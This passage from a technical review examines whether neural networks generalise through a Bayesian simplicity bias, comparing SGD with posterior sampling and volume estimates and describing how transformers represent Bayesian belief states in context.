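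The theorem's bound would hold even if every function were equally likely, so the theorem doesn't prove that networks are biased toward simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and tested for such a bias by experiment. They used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, for which there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. If all of these had been equally likely, a sample of 100 million random networks would almost certainly have contained no repeats. But some functions appeared many times, and all the common ones were simple by a standard measure of compressibility.

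The bound also works in only one direction, since it requires common functions to be simple but allows simple functions to be rare. Skalse gives the example of copying a string of bits from input to output. A very short program can do this, but a standard network has no compact way to represent the rule. When trained only on odd numbers in binary form, the network does not reliably copy even ones.

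#### From simple functions to accurate predictions

A theorem from learning theory connects this prior to accuracy on new data. Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training examples, and let P(U) be their total prior probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, a learner that samples from the posterior has an average error rate E satisfying

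−ln(1 − E) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with two possible labels, δ is 0.01, and the functions that fit the data have a total prior probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>. The right-hand side is (69.3 + 12.2)/999, or about 0.082, which guarantees an error rate below 8%. If the labels are random, the functions that fit them might have a total prior probability of about 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. The bound then rises to 51%, which is no better than guessing. Whether the bound is useful for a given network can therefore depend on whether the data have simple patterns.

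This is an attractive explanation of why networks that can memorise anything still generalise, but the guarantee is for a learner that samples from the posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the solutions with zero training error almost evenly. They noticed that it might not, because the trained weights varied much less than the random weights in their calculations. SGD might favour better solutions than the prior alone would. Only experiments that compare SGD with posterior sampling can establish how large the difference is.

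#### Objections to the argument

AI safety researchers raised several objections when Skalse presented the research to them in 2020. One was that the argument from compression assumes a finite number of weight settings, while the theory of neural networks usually treats weights as continuous. Skalse called the argument an intuition rather than a proof for continuous weights. Another participant pointed out that computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of settings is finite, and Skalse accepted this.

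A more serious objection was that complexity measures for finite sets ignore the distances between inputs. They treat inputs as separate items in a list, but most practical inputs, such as images and temperatures, can be close together or far apart. For example, a rule might label every temperature above 20 degrees "warm". Shuffling the list of temperatures makes the labels look random, even though the rule has not changed. A measure that ignores distance doesn't capture the fact that nearby temperatures get the same label, which may be much of what makes the rule easy to learn.

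Skalse replied that finite measures were only a stand-in for the right one, and that different measures usually gave similar results. The critic answered that measures can be expected to agree only if they describe the same object, and that turning continuous inputs into a list may change the object. Valle Pérez and colleagues had partly addressed the ordering problem by listing their inputs in numerical order. That works for inputs made of seven yes-or-no values, but photographs have no equally natural order. The objection weakens the inference from "compressible" to "simple in the way that matters for real data", but it does not undermine the bound.

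Critics also objected that the argument applied to almost any learning method and so could not explain what was special about neural networks. Skalse agreed that it applied to many methods, but only to those that have many more parameter settings than functions and favour some functions over others. Skalse also saw this breadth as an advantage. Random forests, like neural networks, can start to generalise better again as they grow past the size needed to fit their training data, which suggests a shared cause.

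That reply is reasonable, but a cause shared by all networks cannot explain why some generalise better than others. Skalse conceded that the argument applies in the same way to every network design, even though an image network that looks for the same pattern in every part of a picture has a very different bias from one that treats each pixel separately.

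## Experiments comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones

The theorems do not show how closely ordinary training matches a Bayesian posterior, so researchers have tested this by comparing P<sub>SGD</sub>(f|S), the probability that training ends at the function f, with P<sub>B</sub>(f|S), the probability that guess and check would find f.

These probabilities could easily differ. If rain falls on hilly land with several lakes, P<sub>B</sub> is like a lake's share of the total lake area, and P<sub>SGD</sub> is like its share of the water that drains off the hills. A small lake at the bottom of a long valley can collect more water than a large one on a plateau.

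### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In each of a million runs, they drew random starting weights and trained on 10,000 images until the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its labels for 100 other images, and these labels defined the function it had learned. They estimated each function's P<sub>SGD</sub> as the share of runs that ended at it.

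Mingard and colleagues could not estimate the other probability by guess and check, because a random network would almost never classify all 10,000 training images correctly. They instead used the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network. They calculated its posterior from the training images and drew a million samples of its outputs for the 100 test images. They counted positive outputs as one label and all other outputs as the other.

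Under both methods, the same few tens of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> possible functions carried 90% of the probability. The two probability estimates for each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples.

The functions were also accurate. Only about one in 10<sup>25</sup> of the possible labellings makes three errors or fewer, but the trained networks had an average error rate of 1.88% and the posterior samples 1.61%. Random sampling would therefore have produced good classifiers without SGD, given enough time to find networks that fit the training data.

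Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for photographs of clothing, film reviews and a small scientific dataset, and for several variants of SGD. The match was usually less close when they trained with cross-entropy loss, possibly because they had to use a rougher approximation of the posterior in those cases.

Training settings also affected the error. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on either setting, so it cannot explain these changes. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects, which is reasonable given that a typical function that fits the training data has a 50% error rate. But more than doubling the error rate is a large difference to someone choosing how to train a classifier.

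### How much the match shows

The evidence that the two distributions match comes mainly from graphs with logarithmic scales, without an overall statistic for the agreement. On a graph that covers many powers of ten, a function's probabilities of 20% under one method and 4% under the other look close. A measure of the total difference between the distributions would make it easier to judge what "approximately equal" means.

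The test sets were also small, with only 100 images. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed, so using 200 images could increase the training runs required from a million to a trillion. The experiments also treat two networks as the same function if they behave the same way on those 100 images, even if they behave differently on many others.

Small test sets can also make the agreement look more detailed than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were roughly independent. Suppose 95 of the images are easy and the other five are ambiguous. Those five can be labelled in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways, so 32 functions will carry nearly all the probability. The two methods will then agree on the probabilities of all 32 functions if they agree on the error rate for each of the five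 images. They might agree on those rates even if they produce quite different classifiers, because different classifiers can often misclassify the same images.

Methods with similar accuracy did not always find the same functions. Mingard and colleagues also sampled functions using the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on extremely wide networks. These samples had an average error of 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD, but they missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. The much closer agreement between SGD and the posterior is therefore informative, even if it depends on a fairly small number of difficult images.

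Another objection, made by Peleg and Hein (2024) in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, is that the approximation requires infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't apply to practical ones. Mingard and colleagues chose fairly wide networks for this reason, and cite earlier evidence that the approximation is accurate for networks with random weights. But that evidence is about the prior, and a finite network's posterior could differ more from the approximation because the data can change the network's features.

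The match also became much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. On 50 test images, the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.80% for posterior samples. Training found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at a function that posterior sampling also found.

They argue that the match depends on a strongly biased posterior. In the lake comparison, a lake a billion times larger than its neighbours will probably collect most of the water, whatever the shape of the hills. If the lakes are similar in size, the shape of the hills matters much more. Random labels make the posterior less concentrated, so details of the training process have more influence. If so, SGD should behave most like a posterior sampler on clean data with simple patterns.

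### Guess and check with a few images

The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. This is a weaker claim than P<sub>SGD</sub> ≈ P<sub>B</sub>, because it could be true even if SGD and random sampling favoured different functions, as long as most of the functions that random sampling found generalised well.

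Regions of good solutions can differ enormously in volume because networks have so many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* explains that if one region is twice as wide as another along every weight, its volume is 2<sup>N</sup> times as large, where N is the number of weights. With only 100 weights, it is about 10<sup>30</sup> times as large. Almost any search method would then probably end up in the larger region.

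Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis by guess and check, without using an infinitely wide network as an approximation. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, at random between −1 and 1, and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly. The training sets contained between 2 and 32 images from two categories. The networks they kept were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD, even though LeNet was flexible enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong.

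Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks by training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and compared only networks in the same group. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do far better without this grouping, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses. The volume hypothesis is about typical networks that fit the data, so removing this difference in loss makes the test too favorable to random sampling.

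Peleg and Hein also found a problem with SGD's initial weights. These were drawn between −1 and 1, which made the network's outputs so large that once it classified the training images correctly, the loss and its slope were both close to zero. For example, if the network scores the correct label 0.5 higher than the wrong one, the slope of the usual loss with respect to that difference is about 0.38. If the difference is 20, the slope is about 0.000000002. SGD therefore almost stopped changing the weights, and the boundary between the two categories remained close to the training images.

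With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% from these starting weights, close to the 82.8% that guess and check reached. SGD reached 96.3% from standard, smaller starting weights.

This is a counterexample to any claim that P<sub>SGD</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are always about equal. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the label. Using smaller uniform weights therefore doesn't change the results of guess and check, but it raised SGD's accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points, so guess and check cannot match SGD in both cases.

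Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Almost all of them became more accurate on test images, although they already fit the training images perfectly. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary random weights. With so little data, good solutions seem to occupy a small part of the space, and SGD seems to be biased toward them.

The conflict with the MNIST experiment might come partly from when training stopped. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, while Mingard and colleagues usually stopped as soon as the network made no training errors. But they also continued some runs for 64 passes without training errors, and the results still matched the posterior closely. Another plausible cause is the difference in training set size, 16 images versus 10,000.

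#### Wider and deeper networks

Widening the networks gave further evidence of a bias in SGD. Wider networks were more accurate than narrower ones when trained with SGD, but about as accurate when found by guess and check. The share of random networks that fitted the training images also stayed the same. SGD therefore became better at finding good solutions, even though they were no more common among the wider networks.

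Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that random sampling would not show double descent. In double descent, a network's error on new data rises as the network approaches the size needed to fit its training data, then falls as it grows further. All of Peleg and Hein's networks were large enough to fit the data, and extra width reduced the error only for SGD, as Shah's argument would predict. However, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that Gaussian processes can also show double descent, so gradient descent can't be necessary for it in every kind of model.

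The evidence on depth is less consistent. Peleg and Hein found that extra layers made guess and check less accurate and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. They attribute this to the network's design, since it affected both methods. But in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that depth helps guess and check in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the model multiplies several tables of numbers together. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also found that depth helped in a small network that separated two spirals of points. The effect of depth may depend on the task and the type of network.

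### Measuring volumes on larger datasets

Guess and check soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. Labelling 32 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 4 billion attempts. With 600 images and ten categories, random labels would all be right once in 10<sup>600</sup> attempts. Random networks get every label right more often than random labelling does, but still far too rarely for the method to be practical.

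Some researchers measure the volume around a single trained network instead. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the chance that random weights land in the region where a network's outputs are almost the same as the trained network's. This method works even for a small language model with 31 million weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes experiments comparing ordinary solutions with those from training on deliberately wrong labels. The solutions from wrong labels had much smaller volumes. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because many small regions can have a greater total volume than one large region.

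Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used methods from physics to estimate total volumes of weight space. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as energy, then simulated the atoms' motion to explore the possible weights. For each level of training loss, they estimated how much of the space gave each level of accuracy on new data.

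Networks with the largest volumes usually did better than those trained with SGD. On 250 MNIST images, a typical network at a low training loss was about 76% accurate, compared with 68% for SGD. Typical networks also did better at predicting house prices and recognising objects in photographs, and slightly better or about as well at predicting a property of polymers.

This is good evidence for the volume hypothesis, although the experiments were small. The training sets had between 40 and 2,500 examples, and the MNIST network had only 362 weights. The advantage shrank in wider networks and disappeared at a width of 1,000 units. The version published in 2026 also reports a larger advantage in narrow networks.

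These results give mixed support to the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. Among narrow networks, typical ones that fit the data did better than those SGD found, so SGD was not sampling typical networks there. The difference disappeared at a large width, which is more favourable to the claim, and Mingard and colleagues also used networks about 1,000 units wide. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the two methods find the same functions.

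#### How to count networks without listing them

Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had mostly used hundreds or thousands. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that this difference explained the two earlier groups' opposite conclusions, so they tested ten-category training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

To make counting possible, they restricted each weight to +1 or −1. Their basic network had 75,958 weights, which gives 2<sup>75,958</sup> possible networks. They sorted these into boxes by how many training images and how many test images each network classified correctly. They wanted to estimate g, the relative number of networks in each box, without examining every network.

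The Wang–Landau algorithm does this with a random walk. It begins with the same estimate of g for every box and repeats four steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Run the new network on the training and test images to find its box.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old box)/g(new box), or always accept it if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current box by a factor, which starts at about 2.72.

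Suppose one box contains 1,000 times as many networks as another. At first, the walk spends about 1,000 times as long in the larger box. Every visit raises that box's estimate, which makes later moves into it less likely. The visits even out when its estimate is 1,000 times that of the smaller box, which is the correct ratio. Once the walk has visited all the boxes about equally often, the program replaces the factor in step 4 with its square root, which makes the corrections smaller, and continues until the estimates settle.

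Pakman and colleagues saved time by considering only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies. The longest calculation still took 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, the number of networks fell so sharply on either side of the most common test accuracy that random sampling would almost always find a network with an accuracy near it. The researchers used that accuracy as the result for random sampling.

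#### A gap that shrank but did not close

For the basic network on MNIST, full gradient descent, which uses every training image at each step, did better than random sampling at all three sizes.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full gradient descent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

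Pakman and colleagues repeated this with a deeper network, a wider one and a dataset of clothing photographs. In all six combinations, the difference was smaller with 600 images than with 30, though it did not fall at every step. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. With 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

A smaller difference in percentage points can also be misleading when both methods are improving. In the table, random sampling's error rate is 1.7 times that of gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times with 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grew. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on the clothing photographs. The results support the idea that more data makes random sampling much better, but they are weaker evidence that it is catching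 up with gradient descent.

Randomness in the training steps does not seem to explain the advantage. On MNIST, full-batch gradient descent was more accurate on average than training on small batches in all nine comparisons. The advantage came from following the slope of the loss or from some other part of the training method, and did not require the noise that some theorems use to connect SGD with posterior sampling.

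Using binary weights also limits the conclusion. These weights could only switch sign, while ordinary weights can change by tiny amounts, so the researchers needed a special version of gradient descent. An ordinary network could have a differently shaped solution space and behave differently during training. Nobody has shown that the gap between the two methods would keep shrinking beyond 600 images in these networks. The MNIST experiment with 10,000 images found a slight advantage for the posterior, but it used continuous weights, two categories and the infinitely wide stand-in, so the two experiments' results cannot be treated as a single trend.

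Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the correct answers for new data, which the training set alone doesn't determine. Changing the correct labels for all the test images would make the good solutions bad without changing their volumes. They therefore regard the large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias. Good solutions take up a lot of space when the task has a simple rule and the network makes simple functions common.

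### Weakening the simplicity bias

If this explanation is right, a network with a weaker preference for simple functions should do worse on simple tasks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the preference while keeping the task the same. Earlier work had shown that networks favour simple functions and generalise well, but some other property could have explained why they generalise well.

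The experiments used networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth, S-shaped function, because increasing the spread of the random weights in such networks makes complicated functions more common. The usual function, which turns negative totals into zero, would not have worked, because the spread of the weights barely changes the simplicity bias of networks that use it.

The tasks had seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were 128 possible cases. The researchers trained each network on 64 cases until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64. When the correct rule was simple, networks with a weaker simplicity bias made many more errors. When the rule was very complicated, all the networks did badly. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the 64 training cases did no better than chance on any rule.

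Even in the networks with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function also halves, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If each probability falls a little more slowly, in proportion to 2<sup>−0.8K</sup> for a complexity of K bits, the total for each level grows as 2<sup>0.2K</sup>, so functions that need 50 more bits are about 1,000 times as likely in total.

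Networks with the smaller initial weights were close to the point where these effects cancel. Mingard and colleagues argue that this strength of bias helps explain why networks can represent complicated functions but usually don't learn them when a simple one fits.

They also used Bayes' rule to predict the complexity of the functions that SGD would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong in 10% of cases has a 0.9<sup>64</sup> chance, or about 0.1%, of getting all 64 random training cases right. The predictions were close for both strengths of bias and several amounts of data. This comparison grouped functions by complexity, so it could miss differences between functions of similar complexity.

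Larger starting weights also made networks less accurate on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but the cause is less certain than for the seven-input tasks. For those tasks, the Bayesian calculation predicted the main differences between the networks without involving SGD, so the prior probably explains much of the effect. The researchers couldn't do the same calculation for the photographs, and Peleg and Hein's experiments show that starting weights can affect how well SGD works even when they leave the prior unchanged.

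Mingard and colleagues try to explain only why networks generalise at all when they have far more weights than they need. They accept that SGD can add useful biases, particularly by helping networks learn new features. They also think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably came from biases in training beyond the simplicity bias of random weights.

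## Small networks trained on tasks whose posterior is known

When researchers write the process that generates a network's training data, they know the prior and the likelihood, so they can calculate the correct posterior predictive for any sequence and compare it with the network's output. They cannot do this for photographs of handwritten digits, because nobody knows exactly what probability a perfect Bayesian reasoner would give to each label. Experiments with known posteriors test the in-context sense of "Bayesian", in which a network's weights stay fixed and its forecasts change as it reads.

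### Why training should produce Bayesian forecasts

Suppose each training sequence comes from a new coin whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network receives the tosses one at a time, but never θ, and predicts the next toss.

The chance of one particular sequence of n tosses with h heads is the average of θ<sup>h</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>n−h</sup> over all values of θ, which equals h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. One more head changes this to (h + 1)!(n − h)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing the new chance by the old one gives

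P(next toss is heads) = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

Applying Bayes' rule to θ and averaging the forecasts gives the same answer, which is 0.8 after three heads in three tosses. Out of a million training sequences, about 250,000 begin with three heads, and about 200,000 of those continue with a fourth. Since log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, training pushes the network towards 0.8, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

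*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the general proof that if each training sequence comes from a hidden source drawn from some prior, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the posterior predictive for that prior. The proof describes the best possible function, but it does not show whether a real network can compute that function or whether training will find it. It also does not address a posterior over the network's weights.

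The correct forecast depends on the prior. For the drawer of four fair coins and one bent one, it was 0.737 after three heads. A network trained on coins with every bias equally likely would forecast 0.8. It would update correctly from that prior, but its forecasts for coins from the drawer would be wrong.

### Learning a prior from examples

In 2022, Samuel Müller and colleagues turned this reasoning into a practical method. They chose a prior, generated many artificial datasets from it, and trained a network to read the labelled examples in each dataset and predict a missing label. The trained network can make predictions for a new dataset in a single pass, without the slow calculations that Bayesian methods often need. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites this work as one of several demonstrations that networks can be trained to approximate Bayesian inference.

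TabPFN applies the method to tables of data, such as medical records. It learns from artificial tables, so how well it does on a hospital's records depends partly on whether the artificial tables resemble real ones.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a similar explanation of how language models learn from prompts, although these models' training datasets aren't designed in this way. As Filbry and colleagues summarise it, the model implicitly infers which hidden concept or task underlies the text. Given three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for example, it would assign more probability to the task of judging sentiment and continue the text accordingly. On this account the prior comes from the mixture of tasks in the training text, which suggests that a model should struggle with tasks unlike any in that text.

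### A network that departed from its training prior

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested that implication on a simple problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. A network saw up to 16 inputs and had to predict the output for each, using the earlier inputs and their noisy outputs. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random before training, and varied the number of tasks in the set.

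This problem has two natural Bayesian answers. The first uses only the weight lists in the training set as its prior. The second uses the whole bell-curve distribution from which the researchers drew those lists, and is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while penalising large weights.

An example with one weight shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose the training set contains only the weights 1 and 3, and a new task has a weight of 2.2. The prompt gives five examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 2.2. At the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, someone who considers only 1 and 3 would assign a probability of about 99.97% to 3, while ridge regression would estimate 2.10. More examples would raise that probability further, even though 3 is wrong, and would move the ridge estimate closer to 2.2.

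With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first forecaster and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to depart from the training-set prior. More training on the same tasks moved the network towards the training-set answer below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the network could solve new tasks almost as well as possible, though this meant a slightly higher loss on its training tasks.

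Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes both kinds of behaviour as Bayesian prediction with different priors. This seems the better description, because above the threshold the network updated much as Bayes' rule requires, but from a prior that included tasks it had never seen.

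A likely reason is that memorising 32,768 lists of eight weights requires storing 262,144 numbers, while ridge regression needs one general formula. Consistent with this, larger networks needed more tasks before they switched to ridge regression, and penalising large weights during training lowered the number required. The result is encouraging for getting networks to handle unfamiliar tasks, but it also means that researchers can't work out a network's effective prior just by counting what was in its training data.

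### How closely a network can follow the posterior

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks with so many possible sources that a network could not memorise them. Most of their experiments used transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with fewer than 3 million weights.

In one task, a hidden code paired each of 20 symbols with a different output. The network saw some of the pairs and predicted the output for a new symbol. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible codes, but the correct prediction is simple because every output that hasn't appeared is equally likely. After 16 pairs, each of the four remaining outputs has a probability of 1/4.

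The researchers mainly measured success by entropy in bits, which is 2 for four equally likely outputs and 1 for two. The transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. A network could have the right entropy but favour the wrong outputs, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. For new symbols, about 2.7% of the probability was misplaced.

This is an accurate Bayesian forecast, but it doesn't show that the network evaluates trillions of codes, because it could make the same forecast by keeping a list of the outputs already used.

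In another task, which required more complicated updating, a machine moved at random among five hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing five symbols. Every sequence began with a description of the machine's probabilities, so the network only had to infer the current state from the symbols. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average error of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 symbols, its error was almost 400 times as large, at 0.029 bits, but still far below the 0.40 bits of a plain network without attention. Renaming the hidden states made almost no difference to the transformer's accuracy.

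The researchers then compared four kinds of network, including the LSTM and the newer Mamba. Both update a running summary as they read a sequence, but they use different update rules. A third task tested whether a network could recall the partner of a given symbol from a list of pairs.

| Network | Hidden code, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
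| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.40 | About chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference involves several separate abilities, and that some designs have only some of them. The LSTM could add to a list of used outputs but did not learn to track a changing state or look up a pair. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the large gaps in error between designs, but the small gaps are less informative. Mamba's lead over the transformer might reflect the training settings, since the transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of a similarly sized transformer tuned for the hidden-state task.

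#### What attention does

Attention is the part of a transformer that retrieves information from earlier in the sequence. At each position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with the key, another list of numbers, from each earlier position. It then adds up the information stored at those positions, giving the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query.

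In the hidden-code task, the first layer gave different symbols nearly perpendicular keys, so the network could look up each one without confusing them. In later layers, the queries increasingly matched the possibilities that remained. Near the end of training, the attention patterns barely changed, but the network got better at distinguishing small differences in uncertainty. Its activations spread out along a curve, ordered by the entropy of the correct forecast.

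Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and removing one attention head in the first layer was especially damaging. The researchers call this the "hypothesis-frame head". That name may claim too much, because distinct keys would be useful for any kind of lookup, Bayesian or not. The experiments are better evidence that these parts are necessary than that each performs the step of Bayes' rule its name suggests.

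*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), by the same researchers, offers an explanation, still partly conjectural, of how training produces this arrangement. Attention shifts towards positions that reduce the loss by more than average, while the information stored at those positions changes to suit the queries that use it.

### Predicting a network's internal activity from Bayes' rule

Experiments on belief states bear on both claims about neural networks. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a process after seeing the sequence so far. If a network has to track these probabilities to predict well, researchers should be able to use the mathematics of the process to work out what to look for in the network's activations before examining them. Usually, researchers find a pattern first and then try to name it.

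Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a machine with three hidden states, called A, B and C here after the symbols they usually print. At each step the machine stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then prints the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 or one of the other two symbols, with probability 0.075 each.

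An observer first gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the probabilities become 0.85 for A and 0.075 each for B and C. The state may change before the next symbol, so the probability of A falls to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the probability of each other state rises to 0.11375. If the next symbol is B, the observer multiplies these probabilities by 0.075 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.075 for C, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

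| Symbols seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. Plotting the belief state for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

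The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the machine's next symbol, without giving it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear formula, much like a probe, to convert the 64 numbers in each final-layer activation into three probabilities. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

A formula that draws on 64 numbers might have produced the expected picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal appeared only gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

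#### More than the next symbol

The fractal might appear only because the network computes the probabilities of the next symbol, as any accurate network must, and for this machine those probabilities are enough to work out the belief state. The researchers therefore used another process, which repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a group of three is about to start and one who has just seen its first bit should both give even odds for the next bit, but their belief states differ because they should expect different things after that.

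The network represented such cases differently. The distances between its representations of different situations closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. No single layer contained this pattern, so the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find it. This makes sense because the last layer needs only the information relevant to the next bit.

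This result is stronger evidence for belief states than the picture of the fractal. A linear formula was not guaranteed to work, because a transformer can solve the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, as someone has since shown by building one by hand. But Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had found the beliefs without showing how the network updated them.

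In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explained part of the mechanism. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention processes all the earlier symbols at once. They found that the best approximation attention could make under this restriction starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. For the three-state machine, a symbol's influence should shrink by the same factor at each step. In a version where the chance of moving to each of the other two states was 0.15, the factor was 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55.

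The network's attention followed this rule closely. After the attention step, its activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief states in the way the theory predicted, and the next part of the network turned that fractal into the correct pattern. This is one of the best examples of a theory explaining both what a network's parts represent and how they compute it, though the network was very small.

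The exact posterior takes many numbers to represent when a process has many parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes, each with three internal dimensions. Tracking every combination would take 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 numbers, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. When the processes were independent, separate tracking lost no information, and trained networks used about 10 dimensions. When the processes were not quite independent, networks still began by tracking them separately, then gradually added dimensions that made their predictions more accurate. If training stopped early, the network would therefore represent only an approximate posterior that ignored some of the dependence between the processes.

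### Looking for belief states in language models

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, so researchers cannot calculate the correct belief for a newspaper article. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, partly solved this problem by having a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at each word or part of a word, towards one of eight unrelated features. The active feature usually stayed the same but sometimes changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea could then calculate the belief of an ideal observer who knew this process, and trained a new 110-million-weight model on the text alone.

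A linear formula recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the new model's activations with an R² of 0.49. The formula identified the active feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model reached an R² of 0.41, although the feature in its training text could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the features, and only a small part from capturing how they changed. The experiment extends the study of belief states to realistic text, but the model was still trained on a process the researcher had designed.

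*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for groups of autoencoder features arranged like a triangle or its equivalent with more corners. Some groups might have this shape by chance, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

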